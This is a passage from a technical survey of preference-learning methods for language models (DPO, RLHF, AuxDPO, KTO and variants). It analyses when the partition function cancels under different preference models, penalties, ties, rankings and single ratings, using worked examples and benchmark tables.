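In tests by Yang and colleagues, CPO had a win rate of 32.6% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user queries, compared with 28.9% for DPO. They then deliberately worsened the reference policy by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data. After training from these references, DPO had length-controlled win rates of 15% to 17% on AlpacaEval 2, another benchmark of chat responses, and CPO had 24% to 28%. A larger margin seems to help when the reference policy is poor. The experiment did not include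 RLHF, whose optimal policy depends on the reference in the same way, so it does not show that DPO and RLHF produce different policies.

### Policies that cannot represent the right reward

Theorem 1 allows π to be any distribution over responses, but a real network can represent only some distributions. Its implicit rewards may therefore include none from the true reward's equivalence class.

With unlimited Bradley-Terry data, DPO then settles for the closest fit that Gopalan and colleagues describe, which minimises

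Σ n(x,y,y') · KL( p(y≻y'|x) ‖ p_θ(y≻y'|x) )

where p_θ is the preference probability under the policy's implicit reward, n(x,y,y') is the number of times annotators compared the pair, and the KL divergence is between two yes-or-no outcomes. If some θ matches every preference probability, the sum is zero there and the counts do not matter. Otherwise DPO has to trade errors on some pairs against errors on others, and the counts decide the trade.

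Their one-parameter example shows how much the counts can matter. The true rewards there are 2, 3 and 1, and the implicit rewards are βθ, −βθ and 0, up to a shift. Matching the gap between the first response and the third requires βθ = 1, and matching the gap between the second and the third requires βθ = −2. No value does both. Minimising the sum above for different sets of comparisons gives:

| Pairs that annotators compare | Fitted βθ | Change in the best response's probability |
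| --- | --- | --- |
| First and third only | 1 | Falls |
| First and second only | −0.5 | Rises |
| Second and third only | −2 | Rises |
| All three pairs equally often | −0.43 | Rises |

If two-stage RLHF learns the reward exactly and then trains the same restricted policy, it reaches βθ = −0.5 when β is large. The counts no longer affect the result, because the reward model matches every preference probability before the policy's restriction has any effect.

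The remedy that Gopalan and colleagues propose, AuxDPO, comes from asking which rewards lead RLHF to the same restricted policy. When β is large, the policy stays close to the reference, and two rewards lead to the same parameters if their difference δ satisfies, on average over prompts and over responses from the reference policy,

E[ δ(x,y) ∇ log π_ref(y|x) ] = 0

where the gradient is with respect to the policy's parameters. Prompt-dependent shifts always satisfy this condition, because the gradient of a log-probability averages to zero over the policy's own responses. A restricted policy adds other solutions. In the example, a small change in θ moves probability between the first and second responses and leaves the third almost unchanged, so any δ that is equal for the first two responses qualifies, whatever its value for the third.

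AuxDPO gives every response in the dataset its own adjustable number δ and adds δ(x,y_w) − δ(x,y_l) to the implicit reward gap in the DPO loss. A penalty keeps the δ values close to satisfying the condition above. Without the penalty, they could fit all the labels by themselves and the policy would learn nothing. In the example, the true rewards (2, 3, 1) split into an implicit reward of (−0.5, 0.5, 0), which the policy learns, and a δ of (2.5, 2.5, 1).

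Gopalan and colleagues prove that the minimiser approaches the RLHF policy as β grows, provided that the data determine the preference probability of every pair. The comparisons must therefore again connect all the responses. If annotators compared only the first and third responses, the third response's δ could account for the whole gap, and any θ would fit the data.

In tests on three models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, AuxDPO improved accuracy more than DPO in all twelve combinations of model, benchmark and training data. The largest model, Llama 3.1 8B, started with 25.4% accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Training on UltraFeedback raised this to 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. Training on MMLU-Pro questions instead raised it to 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO.

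AuxDPO also did much better than DPO when only a small part of the network was trainable, as the theory predicts. The separate δ for each response might also contribute to the gains by absorbing mislabelled comparisons.

### When two stages beat one, and when they do not

A reward model can also be too limited to represent the true reward, which puts RLHF at a disadvantage instead. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) analyse both cases in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*. They score each policy on the RLHF objective with the true reward, and assume unlimited Bradley-Terry data and perfect optimisation.

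| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the policy network represent the optimal policy? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | Both methods reach the optimum |
| Yes | No | RLHF finds the best available policy; DPO can do worse and never does better |
| No | Yes | DPO reaches the optimum; RLHF can do worse and never does better |
| No | No | Either can win, with one exception |

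The exception is when the reward model can represent exactly the same rewards as the policy can implicitly, up to prompt-dependent shifts. Both methods then fit the same reward to the same comparisons and produce equally good policies.

Shi and colleagues also consider online DPO, in which annotators compare responses sampled from the policy during training. This changes which pairs the annotators compare, and therefore the weights in the projection. Online DPO can beat both ordinary methods in the exceptional case. But they also give an example in which only the policy is too limited and online DPO remains worse than RLHF, even with a sampling scheme designed to make it follow the RLHF objective.

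They argue that a policy is more likely than a reward model of the same size to lack the capacity it needs. A reward model only scores finished responses, whereas a policy has to choose the first token before the rest exists. The right probability for that token depends on the rewards of all possible continuations and on how likely the reference policy is to produce them. The optimal policy can therefore be complicated even when the reward is simple.

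The same difference can make DPO need more data. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token responses in which each token has d numerical features. The part of the reward that depends on the first token alone uses only k of these features, with k much smaller than d. A reward model that favours sparse solutions can exploit this, so after n comparisons its squared error in the reward gaps is at most of order √(k log d / n). DPO also has to account for what the second token is likely to be, which can involve all d features, so its error is at least of order d/n.

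These rates favour the reward model only while data are scarce. For large n, d/n is smaller, so the bounds no longer show that either method is better. With d = 1,000 and k = 5, and ignoring constants, the crossover is at about 29,000 comparisons. The result also assumes that the reward is sparse, which Shi and colleagues consider plausible for real preferences but do not establish.

Their experiments used GPT-2-large (774 million parameters) and took an existing harmlessness classifier as the true reward. When they froze half of the policy's layers and gave RLHF the true reward, RLHF did better than online DPO. When they trained only the last part of the reward model and left the policy unrestricted, online DPO did better. With 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, a separate reward model predicted preferences more accurately than DPO's implicit reward, especially with fewer comparisons. These results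 agree with the theory, although the models are small and the researchers imposed the limits deliberately.

Shi and colleagues also attribute DPO's win over PPO on film reviews in 2023 to a weak reward model, and PPO's later wins to better reward signals. A weak reward model does not fully explain the 2023 result, because DPO also beat the version of PPO that used the true reward.

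## The exact condition: only reward differences may matter

All rewards in an equivalence class have the same optimal policy, so a preference probability written only in terms of policies must be the same for every reward in the class. Bradley-Terry meets this requirement, as does a much larger family of preference models.

### The criterion

Suppose the preference probability is some function G of the two rewards, p = G(r, r′), where r is the reward of y and r′ the reward of y′. Adding a constant c to both rewards leaves the optimal policy unchanged. If the policy determines p, then p cannot change either:

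G(r + c, r′ + c) = G(r, r′) for every c

Setting c = −r′ gives

p = G(r, r′) = G(r − r′, 0)

The right-hand side depends only on the difference between the rewards, so writing F(z) for G(z, 0) gives p = F(r − r′), a difference model with link F. Conversely, β log Z(x) cancels in every difference model, as it does in Bradley-Terry. The term therefore cancels if and only if the preference model is a difference model.

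Z(x) cancels even if F is not increasing, but a developer needs an increasing F to recover a reward gap from a preference probability. If annotators always pick one of the two responses, F(z) + F(−z) = 1, so F(0) is one half. The link F can also differ between prompts, because each prompt has its own shift. For example, Z(x) would still cancel if annotators were noisier on legal questions than on arithmetic.

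The argument assumes that nothing else fixes the level of the rewards. If a developer knew that rewards averaged zero over the reference policy's responses to each prompt, β log Z(x) would equal β KL(π_ref ‖ π*), which the developer could estimate by sampling. But if the preference model lets the level affect choices, assuming a zero average is a substantive claim about annotators rather than a convention.

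### A ratio of rewards does not work

Take positive rewards and let p = r/(r + r′), where r is the same reward that the policy maximises. Rewards of 2 and 1 give a preference probability of 0.667. Adding 10 to both gives 12/23, or 0.522. The optimal policy is the same in both cases, so nobody could tell from the policy whether annotators split 67 to 33 or 52 to 48. Substituting the policy for the reward shows the problem directly. With a = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) and a′ the same quantity for y′,

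p = ( a + β log Z(x) ) / ( a + a′ + 2β log Z(x) )

and the partition function stays in the formula.

Doubling both rewards leaves the ratio at 0.667 but changes the optimal policy. With β = 1 and equal reference probabilities, the optimal odds of the better response rise from 2.7 to 7.4. Comparisons in this model therefore reveal the level of the rewards, which doesn't affect the optimal policy, but not their unit, which does.

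The formula looks like the older form of Bradley-Terry, γ/(γ + γ′), but the policy maximises a different quantity. In Bradley-Terry, the strength γ is exp(r), and the policy maximises the average of r. *DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Bradley-Terry in words as one option's reward divided by the sum of both rewards, which is right only if "reward" means strength.

DPO would still run on data from the ratio model, but it would treat log r as the reward. Up to normalisation, it would multiply each reference probability by r^(1/β) instead of the correct exp(r/β). Suppose β = 1 and two responses have rewards of 12 and 11 and equal reference probabilities. DPO would make the better response 1.09 times as likely as the other, while the optimal policy would make it 2.7 times as likely.

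### Other links

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) points out that the formula connecting reward and policy comes from the RLHF objective and does not rely on Bradley-Terry. A developer can therefore apply any link function to the implicit reward gap. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, proves that the cancellation works even when the link is unknown. The unknown link then absorbs β, so comparisons no longer determine how far the policy should move from the reference policy. In Kallus's method, the developer sets a limit on the average divergence instead.

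The best-known alternative to the logistic link is the probit link of the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which assumes normally distributed errors. The DPO loss becomes

−log Φ( β log( π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For any smooth link, a comparison with implicit reward gap z has weight F′(z)/F(z) in the gradient. With a logistic link this is the weight σ(−z) from ordinary DPO.

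Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, calculates that at a gap of zero the probit weight is 0.80 and the logistic weight is 0.50, a ratio of about 1.6. That ratio reflects the units, because a standard normal distribution is narrower than a standard logistic one. The table below uses Φ(0.627z), which has the same slope at zero as σ(z), so the remaining differences come from the shapes of the two curves.

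| Implicit reward gap (preferred minus rejected) | Logistic loss | Logistic weight | Probit loss | Probit weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −2 | 2.13 | 0.88 | 2.25 | 1.09 |
| −4 | 4.02 | 0.98 | 5.10 | 1.77 |
| −8 | 8.00 | 1.00 | 15.13 | 3.26 |

The logistic and probit losses barely differ until the policy strongly favors the response the annotator rejected. Beyond that point, the logistic loss grows linearly with the size of the implicit reward gap and the probit loss grows quadratically. At a gap of −8, the logistic model gives the annotator's choice a probability of about 1 in 3,000, and the probit model about 1 in 4 million. Under the probit loss, one such label therefore counts as overwhelming evidence that the implicit rewards are wrong, even if the annotator misclicked.

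Kruzhilov's formulas cover any noise distribution with a finite mean and a positive density everywhere, such as Laplace noise. They exclude Cauchy noise because it has no mean, although Z(x) cancels there too. Kruzhilov adds that the distribution need not be symmetric, which is true of the gradient formula. But if annotators always choose one of the two responses, F(z) and F(−z) must add up to one, so the distribution must be symmetric.

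Kruzhilov shows that the β in the loss is the coefficient of the KL penalty divided by the scale of the annotators' noise. Comparisons can identify only this ratio. A KL coefficient of 0.1 with a noise scale of 1 gives the same loss as 0.2 with a scale of 2.

Graded comparisons also work, provided that their distribution depends only on the reward difference. *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (2025) describes a generalised Bradley-Terry model with the loss log(sinh(s)/s) − cs, where s is the reward difference and c is the annotator's comparison, recorded by moving a slider to any point between −1 and 1. When s = 2, the average slider position under this model is 0.54.

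### Other penalties

The link describes the annotators, but the logarithm inside the DPO loss comes from the KL penalty. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, replace KL with the family of penalties that Pipano and colleagues also study, Σ_y π_ref f(π/π_ref) with f convex, known as f-divergences. At the optimum,

r(x,y) = β f′( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + λ(x) − α(x,y)

The multiplier λ(x), which makes the probabilities add up to one, cancels as before. For KL it equals β log Z(x) − β, but for other penalties it appears inside the inverse of f′, so there is generally no partition function to divide by. The multiplier α(x,y) prevents negative probabilities. It is zero whenever the response has a positive probability, but otherwise it can differ between responses, so it does not cancel.

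Wang and colleagues give three conditions under which α(x,y) is zero everywhere: the reference policy has full support, f′ is invertible, and f′ is undefined at zero. Kallus makes the conditions on f more explicit by requiring f to be strictly convex and twice continuously differentiable, with a slope that falls to −∞ at zero. This last condition is the one that Pipano and colleagues prove necessary. An infinitely steep slope means that taking the last bit of probability from a response always costs more than it gains. The loss then becomes

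−log σ( β f′( π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β f′( π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

Several familiar divergences qualify. In the table, u stands for π/π_ref, and reverse KL is the usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref).

| Penalty | f′(u) | Limit of f′ as u approaches 0 | Does the method work? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reverse KL | log u + 1 | −∞ | Yes |
| Forward KL | −1/u | −∞ | Yes |
| Jensen–Shannon | log(2u/(1+u)) | −∞ | Yes |
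| α-divergence, 0 < α < 1 | (1 − u^(−α))/α | −∞ | Yes |
| Chi-squared | 2(u − 1) | −2 | No |
| Total variation | −1/2 or 1/2 | −1/2 | No |

The earlier three-response example shows how the chi-squared penalty fails. Responses A, B and C have reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and rewards of 1, 0 and −1. With β = 0.5, the optimal policy gives them probabilities of 0.8125, 0.1875 and 0. The formula recovers the reward gap of 1 between A and B, but it gives a gap of 1.625 between A and C instead of the true gap of 2. Any reward for C below −0.625 would produce the same policy.

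*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) repairs the chi-squared penalty by adding KL to it. The combined function is f(u) = ½(u − 1)² + u log u, so f′(u) = u + log u, which falls to −∞ as u approaches 0. Any positive amount of KL is enough for this. In code, the main change to DPO is to replace log u with u + log u, though the paper also clips the implicit reward gap.

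Huang and colleagues add the chi-squared term because KL alone lets the policy move too much probability to responses that the data barely cover. Suppose β = 0.1 and one very rare response has a reward 1 higher than all the others. The KL penalty lets its probability grow by a factor of about 22,000, while the combined penalty allows a factor of about 9. They prove that, with the combined penalty, the amount of data needed to compete with a given policy depends on how well the reference policy covers that policy. For DPO, it generally depends on the worst-covered policy in the class.

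Changing the penalty changes the policy that training aims for, as *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) notes. Changing the link does not; it changes only what training infers from the annotators' choices. For the three-response example with β = 1, the optimal policies are:

| Penalty | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reverse KL | 0.784 | 0.173 | 0.042 |
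| Forward KL | 0.746 | 0.180 | 0.075 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.889 | 0.092 | 0.019 |
| Chi-squared plus KL | 0.666 | 0.246 | 0.088 |

All four policies correspond to the same rewards, and f′ recovers the same gaps from each.

Wang and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data with several penalties. Reverse KL had the highest accuracy, 67.2%, and the least varied output. Jensen–Shannon had an accuracy of 66.8% and slightly more variety, while forward KL had the most variety but an accuracy of only 54.3%. Some of this difference may arise because the same β restrains the policy by different amounts under different penalties. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) proves tighter performance guarantees for a mixture of chi-squared and KL than for KL alone, and looser ones for forward KL. These guarantees are upper bounds on the error, so they do not show which penalty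 performs best.

*New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a drawback of the condition on f. Because f′ falls to −∞, a policy can minimize the loss on a comparison by driving the rejected response's probability to zero, whatever the reference policy. Every penalty that meets the condition therefore shares DPO's lack of a finite optimum on single judgements.

### Which choices a difference model can describe

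A difference model starts from a score. Choice theory starts from the choices and asks when a suitable score exists. Zhou and colleagues adapt a theory that Jean-Paul Doignon and Jean-Claude Falmagne published in 1974, and prove that their axioms imply

p(y≻y'|x) = F( u(x,y) − u(x,y') )

for some score u and some strictly increasing F.

The central axiom is monotonicity. If annotators choose A over B at least as often as K over L, and B over C at least as often as L over M, then they must choose A over C at least as often as K over M. Any difference model has this property, because the gap from A to C is the sum of the gaps from A to B and from B to C. Suppose annotators choose A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% and A over C 72%, but K over L 65%, L over M 65% and K over M 80%. No combination of scores and an increasing link function can fit these rates. Preference cycles also violate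 the axiom.

Three further axioms concern abstention. They use "prefer" to mean "choose at least half the time".

- Annotators who see two copies of the same option always pick one (Zhou and colleagues call this bearability).
- If annotators never abstain between A and B or between A and C, and they prefer A to both or both to A, they never abstain between B and C.
- If annotators prefer one option to another, a chain of options links the two, with a preference in the same direction and no abstention at each step.

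The older theory also needs an axiom called solvability. If one response beats y 40% of the time and another beats y 80% of the time, then for every rate in between, such as 50%, some response must beat y at exactly that rate. A discrete set of texts cannot guarantee this, so Zhou and colleagues add lotteries, in which chance decides which of two responses the annotator gets. Under their expandability axiom, the probability that a lottery beats y is the weighted average of the probabilities for its two responses. A lottery with a 25% chance of the stronger response and a 75% chance of the weaker one then beats y 50% of the time.

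The axioms are stricter than they look, because monotonicity must also hold for lotteries. Take four responses with Bradley-Terry rewards of 2, 1.9, 0.95 and 0. Annotators choose the second over the third 72% of the time, and the third over the fourth equally often. They choose the first over an even lottery between the first and the fourth 69% of the time, and that lottery over the fourth also 69% of the time. Since 69% is less than 72%, monotonicity implies that annotators should choose the first over the fourth no more often than the second over the fourth. Under Bradley-Terry they choose it more often, 88.1% against 87.0%. With a sufficiently varied set of rewards, the same conflict arises for lotteries with any fixed odds. Taken literally, the axioms therefore exclude Bradley-Terry in such cases. Bradley-Terry does satisfy monotonicity if it is required only for the responses themselves,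 but the proof then needs solvability again.

The theorem also does not show that u is the reward a developer wants to maximise. Choices from the ratio model p = r/(r + r′) fit a difference model perfectly with u = log r and a logistic link. DPO fails in this case because it treats log r as the reward, while the developer wants a high average of r. Choices between pairs of responses do not determine whether to average r or log r.

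### Abstention

Bradley-Terry forces a choice. In the theorem of Zhou and colleagues the link satisfies only

F(z) + F(−z) ≤ 1

and whatever is missing from one is the probability of abstaining. If F(3) = 0.90 and F(−3) = 0.04, annotators facing a gap of 3 choose the better response 90% of the time, the worse one 4% of the time, and neither 6% of the time. Abstention depends only on the gap, so the normaliser still cancels.

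Bearability makes F(0) equal to one half, so under the model, annotators never abstain between two responses with equal scores. Zhou and colleagues motivate abstention with options too different to compare, such as two conference speakers with unrelated profiles. But if the two speakers have the same score, the model predicts that everyone will choose between them, even if they are hard to compare.

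The same axiom, bearability, conflicts with one of Zhou and colleagues' applications. SimPO, a variant of DPO, subtracts a fixed margin inside the logistic function, giving the link σ(z − γ). They count this as covered because it satisfies the inequality when γ is not negative. With γ = 1, however, annotators would abstain 46% of the time when comparing two copies of the same response, which the axiom rules out. The margin still allows the cancellation, since the link depends only on the reward difference.

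Economists usually model a button labelled "both are bad" as an outside option with its own utility, which Zhou and colleagues distinguish from their kind of abstention. Suppose the outside option has a utility of 0, both responses have rewards of 0, and choices follow Luce's rule. Annotators then press the button a third of the time. If both rewards increase by 10, annotators almost never press it, although the optimal policy is the same. How often they press it therefore depends on the level of the rewards, which DPO cannot represent. A developer can still discard the cases where annotators pressed the button, because under Luce's rule the remaining choices follow Bradley-Terry.

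### Bregman penalties and the way back to KL

Zhou and colleagues derive the penalty from a requirement about repeated training: a policy that has finished one round should be the best starting point for the next, whatever the new rewards are. They express this with proper losses. A loss for probability forecasts is proper if reporting the true probabilities minimises its expected value. The penalty is then the extra loss from using π_ref as a forecast when the true distribution is π, and this extra loss is always a Bregman divergence:

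D(π ‖ π_ref) = φ(π) − φ(π_ref) − Σ_y g_y(π_ref) ( π(y|x) − π_ref(y|x) )

where φ is a convex function and g_y is its slope with respect to the probability of y. If every response has a positive probability at the optimum, then

r(x,y) = β g_y(π*) − β g_y(π_ref) + λ(x)

and λ(x) cancels between two responses to the same prompt. With φ = Σ_y π log π, the slope is log π + 1, and the difference of slopes is the familiar log-ratio.

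As with f-divergences, the formula requires positive probabilities. With φ = ½ Σ_y π², the slope is π(y|x), so the formula cannot produce a reward gap as large as 2β. Larger gaps make some probabilities zero. Zhou and colleagues keep their formula valid by adding the resulting multiplier to u, but u is then no longer the reward.

The slope g_y must also be computable. If it depends on the probabilities of all possible responses, λ(x) still cancels, but the loss is infeasible to compute for text. DPO avoids this by using a separable loss, in which the loss for response y depends only on the probability of y. For more than two responses, Zhou and colleagues prove that the only separable proper loss is the logarithmic one, up to scaling and constants, so the penalty is again KL.

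With a smooth loss ℓ that is the same for every response, a forecaster minimises Σ_i p_i ℓ(q_i) over forecasts q that add up to one. For the true probabilities p to be the best forecast, p_i ℓ′(p_i) must have the same value for every i. With three or more responses, p_1 can change while p_2 stays fixed and p_3 makes up the difference. Since p_2 ℓ′(p_2) does not change, p_1 ℓ′(p_1) cannot change either. So p ℓ′(p) is constant, and ℓ must be a logarithm plus a constant. With only two responses, fixing one probability fixes the other, so the argument fails and other losses work.

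For example, squared loss, (1 − q_i)², is proper for two responses but not for three. If the true probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the forecast that minimises the expected loss is 0.613, 0.355 and 0.032.

The result restricts only separable losses, so other computable penalties are still possible. Zhou and colleagues get around it by treating the forecast as a separate yes-or-no forecast for each response and adding up the losses. The slope for a response then depends only on that response's probability. With the logarithmic loss, this replaces log π with the log-odds, log(π/(1 − π)), which the preference method ORPO uses. For a long text whose total probability is tiny, log π and the log-odds are almost identical.

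Another of their theorems concerns the outer function of the loss, which is log(1 + e^(−z)) in DPO. They prove that any strictly increasing function of −z can be one half of a proper loss for any link their axioms allow. A proper loss has one half for each outcome, and the theorem constructs the second half to suit the link. DPO-style training instead uses the same function for both outcomes, so the theorem does not support their conclusion that developers can forget about the choice model. With DPO's function, the fitted gap for a pair is always the log-odds of the annotators' choices, which equals the reward gap only if the link is logistic.

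The theorem allows non-convex losses, and Zhou and colleagues tested three on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. Against a model trained with the exponential loss, which is convex, the resulting models had win rates of 44.6%, 54.5% and 53.0%, averaged over two runs. These rates are too close to 50% to favour either convex or non-convex losses.

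## Rankings, ties, single ratings and multi-step behaviour

For any kind of feedback, the shift criterion requires that adding a prompt-dependent amount to the reward not change the probability of an annotator's answer. Rankings and ties meet this criterion, comparisons of multi-step behaviour meet it only under certain conditions, and a thumbs-up on a single response does not meet it.

### Rankings

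The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking of K responses as a series of choices. The annotator picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on, each time choosing a response with probability proportional to exp(r). The probability of the ranking y_1, y_2, …, y_K is

p(y_1 ≻ y_2 ≻ … ≻ y_K | x) = Π_k [ exp(r(x,y_k)) / Σ_{j≥k} exp(r(x,y_j)) ]

With K = 2 this is the Bradley-Terry model. Adding f(x) to every reward multiplies the top and bottom of each fraction by exp(f(x)), which cancels. The partition function cancels in the same way when Rafailov and colleagues substitute the policy for the reward. In terms of the implicit reward r̂, the loss for one ranking is

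−Σ_k log [ exp(r̂(x,y_k)) / Σ_{j≥k} exp(r̂(x,y_j)) ]

A developer can also split a ranking into pairs and use the ordinary DPO loss. For the film-review experiment, Rafailov and colleagues sampled four continuations of each prompt and made six pairs from them. If the Plackett–Luce model is correct, every pair from a ranking follows the Bradley-Terry model, so splitting gives the right rewards with enough data.

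The Plackett–Luce model extends Luce's axiom to longer lists, where it is usually called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Near-duplicate responses violate it, as the red and blue buses did. Suppose a user asks for a weekend plan, and annotators split evenly between a mountain hike (M) and a city museum (C). The developer then adds C′, a copy of C with one word changed. Annotators who prefer the hike rank M first, the others rank it last, and everyone orders C and C′ at random. No one ranks M second, but with equal rewards the model predicts that a third of annotators would.

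The fitted reward now depends on how the developer asks the question, even though the annotators' tastes are the same:

| What annotators report | Fitted reward of M minus that of C | Effect on the odds of M against C when β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A choice between each pair | 0 | None |
| A full ranking of the three | −0.25 | Divided by about 12 |
| The best of the three | 0.69 | Multiplied by 1,024 |

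Pairwise choices do best here because C and C′ never appear together as alternatives to M. The partition function cancels in all three cases, so the cancellation does not prevent this mistake. A model in which near-duplicates share the same random error would fit these annotators and still depend only on reward differences, but its ranking probabilities generally have no simple formula.

### Ties

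Two older extensions of Bradley-Terry let annotators declare a tie. Write d for the reward difference r(x,y) − r(x,y'). In the Rao–Kupper model, annotators cannot perceive small differences, so they declare a tie unless the perceived difference exceeds a threshold α:

p(y≻y'|x) = σ(d − α)

p(tie|x) = (e^(2α) − 1) σ(d − α) σ(−d − α)

The first formula is also the link that SimPO's fixed margin implies, with ties taking the place of abstentions.

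Davidson's model starts from Luce's axiom instead. It keeps the odds of a win against a loss at e^d, as in Bradley-Terry, and makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities:

p(y≻y'|x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d) + 2ν e^(−d/2))

p(tie|x) = 2ν e^(−d/2) p(y≻y'|x)

where ν controls how common ties are. Both models contain the rewards only through d, so the partition function cancels. The table uses α = log 3 and ν = 1, which make equally good responses tie half the time.

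| Reward gap d | Rao–Kupper: win, tie, loss | Davidson: win, tie, loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 25%, 50%, 25% | 25%, 50%, 25% |
| 2 | 71%, 25%, 4% | 53%, 39%, 7% |
| 4 | 95%, 5%, 1% | 78%, 21%, 1% |

The choice between Davidson's model and Rao–Kupper matters even if the developer discards ties. Under Davidson's model, the remaining wins and losses follow Bradley-Terry exactly, so ordinary DPO recovers the right gaps. Under Rao–Kupper, a true gap of 2 produces about 16.5 wins for every loss, and DPO would infer a gap of 2.8.

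Developers often discard ties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* notes that Llama 3's developers dropped pairs of similar responses before running DPO. To test what ties could contribute, the researchers trained BLOOMZ-mt-7b on Chinese–English and French–English translation, and Pythia-2.8B on Reddit summaries. For each source sentence, they sampled 32 translations and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic quality metric. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For summaries, they used a DPO-trained model to find the pair with the smallest implicit reward gap.

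Ordinary DPO needs a winner in every pair, so the researchers labelled the slightly higher-scoring translation in each tied pair as the winner. Adding these pairs made DPO's results worse at nearly every distance from the reference policy. The Rao–Kupper and Davidson losses, given the same pairs marked as ties, performed about as well as DPO trained on clear pairs alone, with a smaller KL divergence. On tied pairs, these losses push the implicit reward gap towards zero, which keeps the policy closer to the reference.

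The researchers also tested whether the implicit rewards could distinguish ties from clear preferences on unseen translation pairs. With β = 0.1 and the Rao–Kupper rule, DPO trained on clear pairs classified 87% of clear pairs correctly but only 33% of ties. It typically gave one of two near-equal translations a much higher reward. Training with the Rao–Kupper loss gave 75% accuracy on clear pairs and 72% on ties.

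These experiments show that the losses work on ties built from a metric or another model. They do not show which preference model describes annotators better, because no annotator declared a tie. The researchers also fixed α and ν rather than estimating them.

### Single ratings

Many products collect a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one response instead of a comparison. The obvious model is that a response earns a thumbs-up with probability σ(r(x,y) − c), where c is the annotator's standard. For the three responses with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and c = 0, the probabilities are 73%, 50% and 27%. Adding 2 to every reward raises them to 95%, 88% and 73%, yet the optimal policy is unchanged. Substituting the policy for the reward gives

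p(thumbs-up) = σ( β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x) − c )

and the partition function remains. No other link would help. If the probability depends only on r and stays the same when r shifts by any amount, it must be the same for every response, and the label carries no information about which is better.

The way out is a standard that moves with the rewards. Suppose annotators judge a response against the average reward of the optimal policy's responses to the same prompt. Adding f(x) raises both by the same amount, and

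r(x,y) − E_π*[r] = β log( π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) − β KL(π* ‖ π_ref)

where the KL divergence is for that prompt alone. The partition function has gone. In the three-response example, the average reward under the optimal policy is 0.742, so A is 0.258 above the standard and B is 0.742 below it.

Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) uses a reference point of this form. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, took the idea from prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and feel losses more strongly. With z for β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref), the loss for one response is

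λ_D [ 1 − σ(r̂(x,y) − z) ] if the label is "desirable"

λ_U [ 1 − σ(z − r̂(x,y)) ] if the label is "undesirable"

The weights λ_D and λ_U let the developer treat the two labels differently, for example when thumbs-down labels are much more common.

Estimating z exactly would require sampling from the policy at every step. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead pair each prompt in a small batch with the response to another prompt, average the log-ratios log(π_θ/π_ref), and replace a negative average with zero. They acknowledge that this estimate is biased. It also gives one number for the whole batch, whereas the reference point in the derivation differs between prompts. If users approve of almost every cooking answer and few chemistry answers, a shared reference point cannot remove that difference, so training makes even a mediocre cooking answer more likely.

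Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that shifting the rewards while the reference point stays fixed changes the values people assign to responses. Whether a shift matters for single ratings therefore depends on what sets the annotator's standard. KTO's reference point, z, also moves as the policy trains, even though the standard annotators used for their labels stays the same.

In experiments with models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat DPO, although most of its labels came from splitting preference pairs into a "desirable" and an "undesirable" response. The reference point accounts for only part of this. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, accuracy on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and a set of hard reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard) was:

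| Training method | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 40.0% | 44.1% |
| KTO | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| KTO with z fixed at zero | 49.5% | 49.0% |
| KTO with −log σ in place of 1 − σ | 42.5% | 43.2% |

Restoring the logarithm removes most of the advantage, so the shape of the loss seems to matter more than the reference point. Without the logarithm, an example's weight in the gradient is proportional to σ(1 − σ), which is 0.25 at the reference point and 0.018 at a distance of 4 in either direction. KTO therefore nearly ignores a "desirable" response whose implicit reward is far below the reference point. This helps if the label is wrong but hurts if the response is good and hard to learn. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO for single ratings and noisy comparisons, and expect DPO to do better on clean comparisons.

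KTO is not a maximum-likelihood method, and like Maximum Preference Optimization, it can miss the RLHF optimum by favouring a narrow majority too strongly. If a prompt has only two possible responses, and the developer splits annotators' choices into single labels and weights them equally, the proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues implies that every KTO update raises the odds of the majority's choice, however high they already are.

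### Multi-step behaviour

An agent or a robot acts in steps, and so does a language model that generates one token at a time. At each step the policy sees a state s, which for text is everything written so far, and chooses an action a. Let V(s) be the score that the optimal policy can expect from state s onwards, with the KL penalty included. It is zero in a terminal state, where the task is over. If each action leads to a known next state s′, the advantage of an action is

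A(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s)

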